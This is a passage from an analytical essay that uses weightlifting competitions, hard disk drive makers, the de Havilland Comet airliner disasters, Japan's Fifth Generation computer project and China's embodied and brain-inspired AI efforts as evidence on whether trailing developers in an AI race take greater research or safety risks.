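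Athletes took more risk when they were behind, but those furthest behind did not take the most. The weight they announced rose from first place to sixth, then fell, and below 17th place it was no different from the leader's. An athlete in sixth place attempted at least 1.8 kg more than the same athlete would have in first, about half the usual increase between attempts. Simpler estimates of this difference are below 1 kg but show the same pattern. The researchers estimate that an extra 1.8 kg lowers the chance of a successful lift by only about two percentage points.

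The reward for moving up a place also mattered. Athletes took noticeably more risk in fourth place, just outside the medals, than in third. They also attempted heavier weights when the next competitor above them was close and the one below was far away, and lighter weights when the reverse was true. Athletes near the bottom of the ranking had little to gain from a gamble, because even a successful lift was unlikely to put them close to a medal.

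This pattern fits models in which a follower gambles only while it still has a reasonable chance. It fits less well with Cabral and Anderson's result that players take risks once they are far enough behind. However, players in their model can make their results more variable without lowering their average progress, while a weightlifter who attempts too much weight fails the lift.

Other studies give a mixed picture:

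- **Bench-press competitions.** Nishihata and Otani (2024), in *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings*, found that lifters attempted heavier weights under pressure from rivals ranked either above or below them. Their success rate fell when they tried to overtake someone. Pressure from below therefore also led lifters who were ahead of a rival to take more risk.
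- **Investment funds and soccer.** Genakos and Pagliero cite earlier studies in which mutual funds that were doing badly by midyear made more volatile investments, and losing soccer teams were more likely to make risky substitutions.
- **Professional teams in two-stage contests.** *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* reports a natural experiment that did not support the expected increase in risk-taking by teams that were behind.

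In a 2017 World Economic Forum article, Genakos compared competitors who are behind to a drug company that turns to riskier projects when it is losing a patent race. The comparison works for research risk but is of little use for understanding cuts to safety, because a failed weightlifting attempt or drug project mainly hurts whoever took the risk.

The possibility of a paradigm jump might also make risk-taking peak further down the ranking in AI than it does in weightlifting. A weightlifter in 17th place has no new technique that would suddenly bring them level with the leader, but a trailing AI developer may believe it has one. None of these studies tests whether risk-taking in AI follows this pattern.

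### What the experiments leave out

The race experiment has no paradigm jump. A player can gain at most half a step on a rival in each round, and nothing can wipe out a lead. Players can't choose between research paths or leave the race to save money. So the experiment can't show whether hope of a jump keeps a trailing developer in the race, or whether it makes that developer more patient.

The experiment also has no shared disaster. A setback harms only the player who suffers it, and the loser keeps their earnings. The stakes are also tiny compared with those in AI, since participants received £2 for about 20 minutes' work and could earn a bonus of up to £5. They made their decisions alone, whereas an AI developer has to consider investors, employees and regulators.

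Researchers could add the missing features to the same game by telling some pairs that both players' progress might return to zero during the race, and by letting one player's setback wipe out both players' earnings. To test whether hope of a jump makes people patient, they would also need setbacks that can happen before the race ends. In some races, a setback would exclude the player who caused it from competing after the reset, and in others that player could continue. If the worked examples are right, players who are behind should wait for a likely reset when a setback would exclude them, and keep gambling when it would not.

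## Hard disk drives: who led after each change of technology

The leapfrogging models suggest that a leader defends its position well while everyone improves the same technology, and less well when a new one arrives. Hard disk drives are a good test of this because makers introduced a smaller size five times between 1978 and 1992. The trade publication *Disk/Trend Report* lists almost every maker, so researchers can count who led after each change instead of relying on famous stories. Because a faulty drive could lose a customer's files but could not cause a disaster for every maker, the industry provides evidence about research risk and leadership, but not about cutting back on safety.

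### How smaller drives replaced larger ones

Until the mid-1970s, nearly all drives used 14-inch disks and went into mainframes, large computers shared by many users. Christensen (1997), in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, compiled the specifications of every drive model introduced between 1975 and 1994 and found that most of the smaller sizes started out worse by existing customers' standards. In 1981, for example, a typical 8-inch drive held 60 megabytes, while a typical 5.25-inch drive held only 10, took five times as long to find data, and cost four times as much per megabyte. But the smaller drive weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and cost $2,000 instead of $3,000, which suited the new desktop computers.

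A new size of drive sold first to makers of a new kind of computer, then took over older markets as it improved. Buyers of minicomputers, the desk-side machines that used 8-inch drives, wanted about 25% more capacity each year, but the capacity of those drives grew by more than 40% a year. By the mid-1980s, 8-inch drives were good enough to replace 14-inch drives in smaller mainframes, and makers of 14-inch drives began to fail.

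The table shows who led each change. Christensen counts a firm as an entrant if it was new to the industry when the change came, so the same firm could be an entrant at one change and an established firm at the next.

| New size | First main use | Entrants | Established firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 inches, 1978 | Minicomputers | Four of the six makers after two years | Two-thirds of 14-inch makers never made one |
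| 5.25 inches, 1980 | Desktop computers | 80% of makers after two years | Half of 8-inch makers had made one by 1985 |
| 3.5 inches, 1984 | Portable computers | Made the first drives and the first large sales | 35% of 5.25-inch makers had made one by 1988 |
| 2.5 inches, 1989 | Notebook computers | Made the first drives, then lost the market | One firm had 95% of the market by the end of 1990 |
| 1.8 inches, 1992 | Heart monitors | 98% of sales in 1995 | 2% of sales in 1995 |

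Established firms knew how to make smaller drives. Seagate, which had pioneered the 5.25-inch drive, had working 3.5-inch prototypes in early 1985. Its customers, such as IBM, wanted at least 40 megabytes for their next desktop computers, but the smaller drives could hold only 20. Executives canceled the project because they expected the same engineers to bring in more revenue by improving 5.25-inch drives. In 1987 a new company, Conner Peripherals, began selling 3.5-inch drives. It took in $113 million in its first year, nearly all of it from the computer maker Compaq. Seagate began selling its own 3.5-inch drives in 1988.

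### New skills and new customers

In 1986 the management scholars Tushman and Anderson divided major technological changes into two types, according to AcaWiki's summary of *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*. Competence-enhancing changes build on existing firms' skills and knowledge, while competence-destroying changes require new ones. One would expect leaders to do worst when a change makes their skills useless.

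Contrary to what one might expect, the need for new skills didn't give entrants the lead in disk drives. To pack more data onto each disk, makers had to replace the head, the part that reads and writes data. They had ground the old heads out of a material called ferrite, but they made the new ones by depositing thin films of metal and etching them with light, much as chipmakers do. Established firms led this change even though it required very different skills, and IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million on it. Entrants led the move to smaller drives, which required few new skills because the early models mostly used standard parts.

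Christensen concluded that the outcome depended on whether existing customers wanted the new product. He calls a change sustaining if it gives existing customers more of what they already value, and disruptive if it gives them less of that but appeals to new buyers. Established firms led every sustaining change, however difficult, and entrants led every disruptive one. He counts the 2.5-inch drive as sustaining, because the laptop makers that already bought 3.5-inch drives wanted something smaller and lighter.

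On this account, the leaders' skills stayed valuable, but demand from existing customers kept them working on larger drives for too long. An AI leader could have the same problem if a new approach is at first worse at the tasks the leader's customers pay for. If the new approach is better at those tasks from the start, the disk drive record suggests the leader will adopt it quickly.

Established disk-drive firms paid for the hardest research, which is another difference from many leapfrogging models, where the leader plays safe while the follower gambles on uncertain research. The pioneers of thin-film disks, for example, each spent more than eight years and $50 million on them. About 60 firms entered the industry between 1982 and 1986, but only four used thin-film heads in their first products, and all four failed commercially. The makers of the first smaller drives mostly used proven parts.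 They gambled on finding buyers, because in 1980 nobody could be sure that many people would ever want a hard drive on their desk.

### Whether trailing firms innovated more

An entrant has no position in the old race, so it differs somewhat from a trailing firm. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner 1997) found that drive makers behind the leader innovated more, after controlling for technological opportunities, shortages of money and the turnover of firms. This agrees with Reinganum's argument that a firm with less to lose has more reason to hurry.

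The effect was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers and when many firms were entering the industry. In both cases, a firm probably has less reason to respond to any particular rival. This suggests that trailing firms were reacting to competition, not just finding it easier to improve from a low starting point.

A firm can innovate more without taking the lead. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* presents a model of an innovation race and tests it on drive makers from 1977 to 1997. In the model, small firms sell their innovations themselves when they pioneer a new product generation, but license them to other firms when the generation is mature. The leader in a mature generation stays ahead. A trailing firm's extra research may therefore strengthen the leader, unless a new generation gives the trailing firm its own market.

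### Why established firms moved late

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured three forces that affect when an established firm adopts a new technology. The first is cannibalization, in which a new product takes sales from the firm's old one. Suppose an established firm earns 10 a year from old drives. If it adds a new drive that earns 9 and earnings from its old drives fall to 4, it gains 3, while a newcomer selling the same new drive gains 9. The second force is preemption, since an established firm that moves early can discourage rivals from entering. The third is any difference between established firms and newcomers in the cost of adopting the technology.

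The study covers the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, which competed directly for use in desktop computers. Igami first estimated how readily buyers switched between the sizes, then what a firm would earn against any given set of competitors. Next, he estimated the adoption costs that best explained firms' decisions each year to leave, wait or adopt. He could then remove one force at a time from the model and simulate the industry without it.

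The table gives the results from an earlier version of the paper, Igami (2013). The lag is the difference between the share of entrants and the share of established firms that had adopted the new size, averaged over the years.

| Simulation | Lag of established firms, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All three forces | 10.3 |
| No cannibalization | 5.3 |
| No difference in cost | 16.5 |
| No preemption | 51.7 |

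Cannibalization accounts for about half of the lag in this version and at least 57% in the published one. Without preemption, established firms would have been much slower still. The estimated chance that an established firm would adopt the new size in a given year peaked at 37% around 1988, just before sales took off. It then fell to 1%, because about a dozen firms already made the new drives and another would have earned too little.

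Cost did not hold established firms back, since adopting the new size cost them 2.0 in the model's units, compared with 4.6 for an entrant. But an entrant could recover about 4.0 by leaving the industry, so Igami thinks entrants may still have been better at the innovation itself.

The model assumes that firms correctly foresaw how demand would grow, so it can't show how much of the delay came from managers underestimating the new market, as Christensen believes they did. Cannibalization is probably weaker in AI, where leaders routinely replace their own models within months. It would be stronger if a new approach threatened income from data centers that a leader had already paid for.

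### How often a bet on a new size succeeded

By Christensen's count, 17 firms made disk drives in 1976. By 1995, all of their drive businesses except IBM's had failed or changed owners. Another 129 firms entered the industry during that period, and 109 of them (84%) failed, even though many had far less time to fail. The industry kept shrinking, and Igami and Uetake (2016) report that the number of global makers fell from a dozen to three within 20 years.

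Even the firms that introduced a new drive size first often lost to later ones. Rodime, a Scottish entrant, developed the first 3.5-inch drive in 1984, but the size sold poorly until Conner released its version three years later. Another entrant, Prairietek, introduced the 2.5-inch drive in 1989 and captured nearly all of the $30 million market. Conner, by then an established firm, released its own version in early 1990, and Prairietek went bankrupt in late 1991.

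Someone who studies reversals by working backward from a famous winner will usually find a small firm that bet on a new technology and a large one that ignored it. They will tend to miss the small firms that made the same bet and disappeared, and the large ones that adapted without much drama. To estimate the odds of success, we need to count every firm that made the bet.

Christensen's database avoids much of this problem because it covers the whole industry, but his two categories, sustaining and disruptive, leave room for judgment. A researcher who labels a change only after learning who won can make almost any result fit the rule that entrants lead disruptive changes. Like earlier small drives, the 2.5-inch drive held less than its predecessor, the 3.5-inch drive, but an established firm won and Christensen classed the change as sustaining. He had a good reason, since existing customers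 wanted the smaller drive, but a firm deciding whether to bet would have had to know that in advance.

The wider theory of disruptive innovation remains in dispute. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, questions how well it describes what happens in business, while Christensen and colleagues (2018) argue that people still widely misunderstand its core concepts.

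King and Tucci (2002), in *Incumbent Entry into New Market Niches*, studied nearly all drive makers from 1976 to 1995, 174 organizations in total, rather than selected cases. More experienced firms were more likely to adopt a new drive size, the opposite of what we would expect if success with old drives made firms rigid. A firm with one standard deviation more production and sales experience had 86% higher odds of adopting the next size in a given year.

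Experienced firms also sold more after they moved. King and Tucci estimate that the average firm that adopted the 5.25-inch drive sold 87,000 drives and would have sold 6,000 if it had stayed out. The average firm that stayed out sold 3,000 and would have sold 18,000 if it had moved. These estimates leave out the cost of moving and the extra competition if every firm had moved.

Eight of the ten largest makers in 1995 had started with an earlier size of drive, five of them with 14-inch drives. This contradicts Christensen's statement that every 14-inch maker eventually left the industry. But he also lists IBM, Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC among the survivors, so he may have meant only firms that made drives for other companies. The other two, Samsung and the Compaq-financed Conner, were hardly small outsiders.

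Both accounts can be largely right, because entrants may lead a new size at first while experienced firms catch up and last longer. King and Tucci suggest that experience might hold back only the very top firms. They found no significant sign that the top five were slower, but their sample included so few leading firms that they could easily have missed a real difference.

A firm that was making the previous size also had about 2.3 times the odds of adopting the next one, which King and Tucci take as a sign that skipping a size was difficult. A trailing firm that expected another change therefore had some reason to keep competing in the current size. But a firm could miss one change and still recover. Quantum was one of the four leading makers of 8-inch drives and never became a significant maker of 5.25-inch drives, but by 1991 it was an established maker of 3.5-inch drives and had introduced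 a 2.5-inch model.

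## The de Havilland Comet: a trailing industry bets on jet airliners

An airliner that fails can kill everyone on board, so the case of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, can help show whether a trailing developer that bets on a new paradigm also cuts safety. The disk drive case can't show this. The Comet is a single famous case, so it can't show how often such bets end badly. But a public inquiry examined the designers' decisions in enough detail to tell whether the design was rushed or was careful and failed anyway.

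### Why Britain bet on jets

American makers were well ahead in airliners at the end of the Second World War. They sold aircraft designed for passengers, such as the Lockheed Constellation, while British makers offered converted wartime transports, such as the Avro York, according to *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters*, a lecture by the University of Birmingham metallurgist Withey (2019). Even Britain's state airline, the British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), flew Constellations.

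During the war, the British government had asked a committee under Lord Brabazon to plan the country's postwar airliners. One of its proposals was a fast transatlantic mail plane. Most experts thought jet engines were too unreliable and used too much fuel for the job, but Geoffrey de Havilland, who sat on the committee, argued for a jet, and the committee agreed. His company won the contract.

De Havilland had built only military aircraft during the war, and it decided against making another conventional airliner. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) records its chief designer's testimony that the company expected to produce an aircraft a step ahead of existing ones because it had experience with jet fighters and owned an engine company. As in the model by Brezis and colleagues, the side weaker in the old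 technology had less to lose by abandoning it.

The company carried only part of the research risk. BOAC and the Minister of Supply signed a contract in January 1947, two and a half years before the first Comet flew. The government had also backed less radical designs. The Vickers Viscount, another of the committee's projects, used turboprops, which are jet engines that drive propellers. It entered service in 1953, and Vickers sold 445 of them, nearly four times the number of Comets sold in all versions.

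### From first service to the return in 1958

The Comet first flew in July 1949 and began carrying passengers on May 2, 1952, from London to Johannesburg. By the following spring it had cut the journey from London to Tokyo in half, to a day and a half. Britain now had the most advanced airliner in the world.

On May 2, 1953, a Comet broke up in a violent storm near Calcutta, killing 43 people. An Indian court blamed the storm, and the later British inquiry saw no good reason to disagree. On January 10, 1954, a second Comet, known as Yoke Peter after the last letters of its registration, broke up in good weather near the Italian island of Elba. All 35 people on board died.

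BOAC stopped its Comet flights at once. A committee of engineers from the airline, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which set Britain's airworthiness rules, looked for possible causes and ordered many modifications. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause but had no proof. Flights resumed on March 23. Sixteen days later, a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and the government withdrew the Comet's airworthiness certificate.

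The Comet did not return to airline service until 1958, as the redesigned Comet 4. It made the first scheduled jet crossing of the Atlantic on October 4. The American airline Pan Am began flying the Boeing 707 across the Atlantic on October 26, so Britain's lead had shrunk to about three weeks.

### How a strength test hid metal fatigue

The Comet had to cruise above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners, to carry enough passengers far enough to be profitable. The air at that height is too thin to breathe, so the cabin had to hold air at a higher pressure. The difference between the pressure inside and outside was 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50% more than usual.

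Every flight stretched the cabin's metal skin and then let it relax. Metal that easily bears a load once can crack after bearing it thousands of times, a process engineers call fatigue. The cracks tend to start where an opening concentrates the stress, such as the corner of a window or the edge of a bolt hole.

British rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without lasting damage. De Havilland tested the Comet's cabin to twice its working pressure. The company and the Air Registration Board both believed a cabin that passed this test would not fail from fatigue in service.

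In 1953, while officials were drafting the first fatigue rules for pressurized cabins, de Havilland resumed testing the front section of a cabin that it had already tested to double pressure. It pressurized the section about 16,000 more times, for a total of about 18,000 cycles, before the skin cracked at the corner of a window. De Havilland expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life, and none had yet made more than about 800, so the margin looked ample.

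But the earlier test had made the section last longer. At double pressure, the metal near the window corners had stretched too far to spring back. When the pressure fell, the surrounding metal did spring back and squeezed the stretched patches. This squeeze offset part of the tension in every later cycle. Comets in service had never been pressurized to more than one and a third times the working pressure, so they lacked this protection.

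After the Naples accident, the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research center, put a Comet from BOAC's fleet in a water tank and simulated repeated flights. Its engineers used water because a cabin full of compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb. The cabin failed at the corner of an escape-hatch window.

| Cabin | Highest pressure applied, as a multiple of working pressure | Pressurizations before failure |
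|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | 2 | 18,000 |
| Comet in the water tank | 1.33 | 3,060, of which 1,230 in flight |
| Comet lost near Elba | 1.33 | 1,290 |
| Comet lost near Naples (cause not proved) | 1.33 | 900 |

According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's case study *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the significant misstep was using the same fuselage for both tests. The court thought this at least partly explained the contradictory results. The test section also ended in a stiff bulkhead near the windows, which may have changed the stresses around them.

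A single specimen was weak evidence in any case. Cabins built to the same drawings differ slightly, and the court heard that the lives of highly stressed structures can differ by a factor of at least nine. At that ratio, one cabin might last 18,000 cycles and another only 2,000. The draft civil rules allowed for this variation by specifying 15,000 cycles at 1.25 times the working pressure, but de Havilland's 1953 test used only the working pressure.

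The result misled engineers again after the Elba accident. De Havilland's designers did not suspect the cabin because they thought the 18,000 cycles had shown it was safe.

### What the inquiry and later engineers concluded

The court found that fatigue of the pressure cabin had destroyed Yoke Peter. The Naples wreckage lay too deep to recover, so the court could say only that the same explanation seemed to fit that crash. It found no one negligent. In its view, de Havilland had followed what was then good engineering practice, and the aircraft had been airworthy as far as anyone could reasonably have known.

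Metal fatigue was known long before the Comet. *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*, by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, traces published work on it back to 1837. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reports that the government's lawyer opened the inquiry by citing Nevil Shute's novel *No Highway*, whose hero predicts that metal fatigue will bring down an airliner. By 1951, designers were testing wings for fatigue, but they did not realize until about the middle of 1952 that pressure cabins needed similar tests.

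De Havilland had calculated an average stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners, less than half of what the metal could bear. Measurements after the accidents showed a peak of about 43,000 at the edge of a window. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report excuses the company for relying on tests instead of more detailed calculations, but recommends wider use of existing methods for calculating and measuring such stresses. De Havilland's chief structural engineer knew that the earlier high-pressure test might have lengthened the section's life. He thought the margin was large enough to cover this, and the court considered his view reasonable at the time. The danger was therefore foreseeable, but engineers badly underestimated it.

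Later work puts more of the blame on how de Havilland built the aircraft. Withey argues that punching rivets through the skin left tiny cracks, and that a flaw about 1.5 mm long at a bolt hole started the Elba failure. The hole was near a roof window that covered a radio aerial, so the popular story that a square passenger window failed is wrong.

Withey used the Paris law, a 1963 formula for crack growth. In his calculation, each flight lengthens the crack by an amount proportional to (σ√(πa))⁵, where a is the crack's length and σ is the stress on the metal. Starting from a 1.5 mm flaw and a calculated stress of 128 megapascals, he estimated a life of 1,272 flights, close to the actual 1,290.

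The match is less impressive than it looks, because small changes in the inputs change the estimate a lot. With a stress of 69 megapascals, which engineers measured in the general skin of a Comet, the same formula gives about 28,000 flights. The calculation still shows how much a small flaw could matter. If the initial crack had been 0.5 mm long, the estimate at the higher stress would rise from 1,272 to about 6,600 flights.

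### Haste, low spending or an unknown hazard

The original design shows little sign of haste. De Havilland wanted to be first and had competition from the Avro Jetliner, which first flew only two weeks after the Comet. But the Comet then went through almost three years of testing and preparation before it carried paying passengers.

The decision to resume flights in March 1954 is harder to defend. The government's safety advisers acknowledged that nobody had found a satisfactory cause for the Elba accident but saw no justification for special restrictions. The fleet had been out of service for 71 days. When the Royal Aircraft Establishment later decided to test a whole cabin, it took 67 days to build the tank and make the cabin fail. A similar test begun in January might have exposed the problem before the Naples flight. This judgment relies partly on hindsight, since the engineers believed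 that de Havilland had already tested the cabin thoroughly. BOAC had also grounded the aircraft voluntarily, which suggests that it did not care only about speed.

Low safety spending is an even weaker explanation. De Havilland tested the cabin to a higher pressure than the rules required, and nobody at the inquiry suggested that it had knowingly taken unnecessary risks. A second, unused test section would probably have revealed the problem. Bent, an engineer, points out in *Readers letters* that modern programs use separate specimens for strength and fatigue tests. But de Havilland had built its section before anyone planned a full fatigue test, and the court did not attribute the section's reuse to cost.

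The new technology left little room for extra strength. The Comet's engines were weak by later standards, so de Havilland kept the aircraft light, with a skin only 0.7 mm thick over most of the cabin. According to Withey, strengthening the original Comet would have made it too heavy to earn money as an airliner. The first version of a new technology may be profitable only with thin safety margins, however much its maker spends on testing.

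The accidents therefore happened mainly because engineers did not yet understand a hazard well enough. De Havilland took more care than the rules demanded and still produced a more dangerous aircraft, because its main safety test was designed for an older kind of airliner. In the race models, by contrast, danger rises because developers choose to be less careful. Independent oversight did not help, because the Air Registration Board shared the company's mistaken belief about the test.

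### What Boeing gained by going second

Boeing started work on a jet before the Comet failed. It spent $16 million on a prototype, the 367-80, without a committed customer. The prototype first flew on July 15, 1954, three weeks after the Comet cabin failed in the tank, so its design can hardly have drawn on that result. But the 707, which Boeing developed from the prototype, did not enter service until 1958, so Boeing had four years to use what the British had learned.

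De Havilland published its findings and discussed them with foreign organizations, according to Aerossurance. The main lessons were that a pressure cabin has a limited life and that engineers must test a complete cabin that has not been through a strength test. Britain made the second lesson a rule in 1956.

A related lesson was to design aircraft to withstand cracks as well as to prevent them. De Havilland had used a "safe-life" approach, in which engineers estimate how long a part will last and repair or replace it before then. Boeing made the 707 "fail-safe", so that if one part cracked, others would carry the load and stop the crack from spreading. Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2015) credit the Comet accidents with making the industry aware of how important this approach was. It is less clear how much Boeing changed because of the accidents, since the FAA describes the two approaches as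 different philosophies, not as a mistake and its correction. Douglas, the other large American maker, also had the findings well before its DC-8 entered service in 1959, but it is hard to trace particular features of the DC-8 to them.

The pioneer paid most of the cost of these lessons. The British transport minister told Parliament in February 1955 that the original Comets would need extensive and costly changes before airlines could fly them again, according to Hansard (1955), the official record of debates. He expected new British pressurized aircraft to need tank tests, but left open whether Britain would require them for foreign aircraft.

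Boeing eventually built 1,010 aircraft of the 707 family, while de Havilland built 77 Comet 4s. The accidents were only part of the reason. The original Comet carried just 36 passengers, and its 1,750-mile range was too short to cross the Atlantic nonstop, so a larger American jet might have overtaken it anyway. But the grounding deprived de Havilland of more than four years in which it could have improved the aircraft and won customers.

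The Comet case supports a leader letting a rival test a new approach first, as in the model by Choi and colleagues, provided the leader prepares its own version in the meantime. Boeing could learn from the Comet because the British published what went wrong and de Havilland had not yet captured the market. An AI leader might have neither advantage, since a rival could keep the details of a failure secret or win over customers within months. The Comet crashes also did not harm Boeing, whereas waiting would not protect an AI leader from a shared disaster.

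## Japan's Fifth Generation project and China's alternative routes in AI

The British government shared the risk of the Comet airliner by ordering it before it flew. Japan and China went further in computing. Each was behind the leader and backed a different approach for its whole national industry. Japan's bet ran from 1982 to 1992 and failed, while China's bets in AI are still under way. Unlike a company, a state can easily pay for several approaches at once, and it also writes the safety rules.

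### A computer built for logic

Around 1980, Japanese computer makers were following IBM, and some sold mainframes designed to run IBM's software. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry wanted them to lead instead. In 1982 it launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, named as the successor to four generations of hardware that began with vacuum tubes and transistors. A new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, ran the project with researchers on loan from the big manufacturers. The project spent a little more than 50 billion yen over ten years, about $400 million at 1992 exchange rates.

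The project bet on logic programming combined with parallel computing. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules instead of the step-by-step instructions of an ordinary program, and the computer works out what follows from them. Given the fact that Aiko is Ken's mother and the rule that every mother is a parent, it can infer that Aiko is Ken's parent. A computer can often try many rules at once, so the planners expected logic programs to run well on machines with hundreds of processors.

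Japan's Fifth Generation project aimed to build computers that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second, when a typical workstation managed about 100,000. Its planners hoped this speed would let computers understand speech, translate between languages and give expert advice.

ICOT built much of the hardware and software it had planned. Its engineers produced several parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors, along with an operating system and a programming language called KL1. They also wrote trial programs for legal reasoning, gene analysis and chip design. But there was never a commercial market for the machines, and they fell far short of conversing like a person.

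One problem was that KL1 gave up part of what had made logic attractive for AI in order to suit the parallel machines. A program in Prolog, the best-known logic language, tries one rule and goes back to try another if the first leads nowhere. This is hard to coordinate across hundreds of processors, so when several rules might apply, KL1 commits to one whose conditions hold and discards the others for good. If a Prolog program looking for a route through a city reaches a dead end, it returns to the last junction, whereas a KL1 program is stuck there unless the programmer has written the search by hand.

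The other problem was that ordinary computers kept improving. If ordinary computers get 50% faster every year, a special machine that starts out running logic programs five times as fast as an ordinary computer of the same price loses its advantage after four years. Makers of general-purpose chips and workstations sold enough of them to afford frequent redesigns, while ICOT built its machines in small numbers. By the early 1990s, cheap workstations had overtaken the specialized hardware, and researchers later rewrote KL1 to run on them.

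In most of the leapfrogging models, a follower succeeds if it passes the leader's current position. Japan's planners needed to beat the general-purpose computers that would exist ten years later, and they badly underestimated how much those computers would improve.

### How the leaders reacted before any result

Foreign governments and companies reacted before they knew whether the Japanese approach would work. Japan had invited Britain to take part, and a British delegation visited in October 1981 to discuss it. Britain then set up its own national program, and the United States responded with a military program and an industrial consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC).

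| Response | Start | Budget | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing Initiative, US Defense Department | 1983 | About $1 billion over ten years | Parallel computers, machine vision, speech recognition and military uses of AI |
| MCC, a consortium of US companies | 1982 | Roughly $65 million a year in the mid-1980s | Chip packaging, software, computer design and AI |
| Alvey Programme, Britain | 1984 | £350 million, including £200 million from the government | Chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and user interfaces |

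All three were under way before ICOT had a working parallel machine. The American military program alone cost about two and a half times as much as the Japanese project. Some of this spending would have happened anyway, because American defense researchers already wanted a large computing program, though the Japanese threat helped them get it. Although the paradigm jump never came, a follower's hope of one changed what the leaders did.

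The leading countries hedged against Japan's bet without copying it closely. The Strategic Computing Initiative paid for several kinds of parallel computer, and the Alvey Programme treated knowledge-based systems as one of four fields. IBM, which Japan most wanted to overtake, did not join MCC. These hedges cost little for countries of this size and didn't slow the development of general-purpose computers, which eventually prevailed.

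The Japanese project took large research risks but did not visibly cut back on safety. Japan had no AI safety rules to loosen, and a machine that reasoned about legal cases in a laboratory could do little harm. The American response raised more serious safety questions, because its planned products included a self-driving military vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. The group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility objected at the time that such systems would be unreliable in situations their designers had not foreseen. Congress loosened antitrust rules, not safety rules, in 1984, when it reduced the damages that companies in joint research ventures such as MCC might have to pay.

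### Changing lanes to overtake

Chinese economists and officials call this kind of bet "changing lanes to overtake" (换道超车). Its best-known success is the electric car. Wan Gang, an engineer who had worked for Audi in Germany, returned to China in 2000. He argued in a paper for the country's leaders that China could not overtake foreign makers of combustion engines and should leapfrog to electric cars instead, according to the economist Kong Yam Tan (2026). Wan also wanted to reduce China's dependence on foreign oil (Los Angeles Times, 2018).

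In *中国新能源汽车何以实现换道超车*, a study of China's electric-car industry, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) at Peking University set out three conditions under which a country can expect to overtake by changing lanes. Its companies must already be fairly close to the technical frontier, products must have short development cycles, and the industry must depend more on skilled people than on expensive factories and equipment. Electric cars fitted these conditions well. Chinese companies started out roughly level with foreign ones in fully electric technology around 2000, and a new electric model took one to two years to develop, compared with four to six for a combustion car.

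The bet still took a long time to succeed. The government wanted 50,000 electric and other new-energy vehicles in public fleets by 2012, but had only about 23,000 at the end of that year, and private buyers had bought just 4,400. Howell, Lee and Heal (2015), in *Leapfrogging or Stalling Out?*, judged that progress had fallen far short of the country's goals. Then subsidies of up to about half the price of a car, tax cuts and easier access to license plates helped raise annual sales from 18,000 to 330,000 in two years. By 2022, electric and plug-in cars made up about a quarter of the Chinese market. Someone who judged the policy after ten years, as most people judged the Fifth Generation project, would have called it a failure.

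The subsidies also attracted fraud. In 2016 investigators found that five bus makers had invented sales to collect them, in a scandal involving billions of yuan. The government responded with stricter technical requirements, closer monitoring and heavier penalties. Wang and colleagues think this readiness to correct mistakes was one reason for the policy's success. But they identified their conditions for success after the policy had worked, so those conditions may be less reliable for predicting whether another policy will work.

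They also describe AI as a field in which China is gradually overtaking by changing lanes. But large language models don't fit their conditions well, because training a leading one takes data centers that cost billions of dollars. The policy fits better with an approach that needs less computing power or uses something China already has in abundance, such as factories.

### Robots, brain-like systems and simulated physics

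The approach with the most official support is embodied AI, which learns and acts through a body such as a robot, drone or car. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces its rise through government documents. In May 2023, Beijing's city government listed embodied and brain-like intelligence among "new paths" to general AI. The national government's annual work report first mentioned embodied intelligence in March 2025, and by then the city of Beijing had a plan to put 10,000 robots to work by 2027.

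Supporters of embodied AI argue that a robot can test its expectations against the world, which text only describes. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, describes the sequence many Chinese researchers have in mind. A developer first trains a model on text, images and video, then adds a world model that predicts the results of actions, and finally a body to carry them out. The differences between predicted and actual results become new training data. This cycle is much slower than one in which AI improves its own code, but it never runs out of new data, and China's manufacturers can supply many robots to collect it. Caixin's *China's Auto Industry Bets Self-Driving Cars Will Lead to Embodied AI* (2026) suggests that self-driving cars could be the first large-scale use of this cycle.

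Brain-inspired AI is a sharper break with current methods. Many of its researchers work on spiking neural networks, in which an artificial neuron sends a signal only when its inputs pass a threshold. A chip designed for such a network uses little energy while most of its neurons are inactive. In *Recent advances and future prospects in brain-inspired artificial intelligence research*, Yang, Shen and colleagues hope that this work will give China a leapfrog breakthrough. In *DeepSeek or ChatGPT* (2025), a state-funded editorial, Bai, Chen and colleagues also ask whether such work can "achieve leapfrog development".

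A third group of developers works on simulating physics. Most world models learn how objects move from large amounts of video. In June 2026 the Shanghai company Fysics AI launched a world model with the laws of physics written into its code (Feng, 2026, *How a Chinese physical AI start-up's new paradigm bypasses US road maps*). Such a model should make fewer impossible predictions in unusual situations, since it doesn't depend on examples of similar cases. Programmers have long written physical laws into simulators for games and engineering, though the company describes its approach as a new paradigm.

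China pursues all of these alongside large language models, as CSET pointed out in a commentary. The March 2026 Five-Year Plan calls for both developing general-purpose large models and exploring paths to general AI through embodied and other systems. This differs greatly from the Fifth Generation project, which tied its hardware, programming language and applications to one idea.

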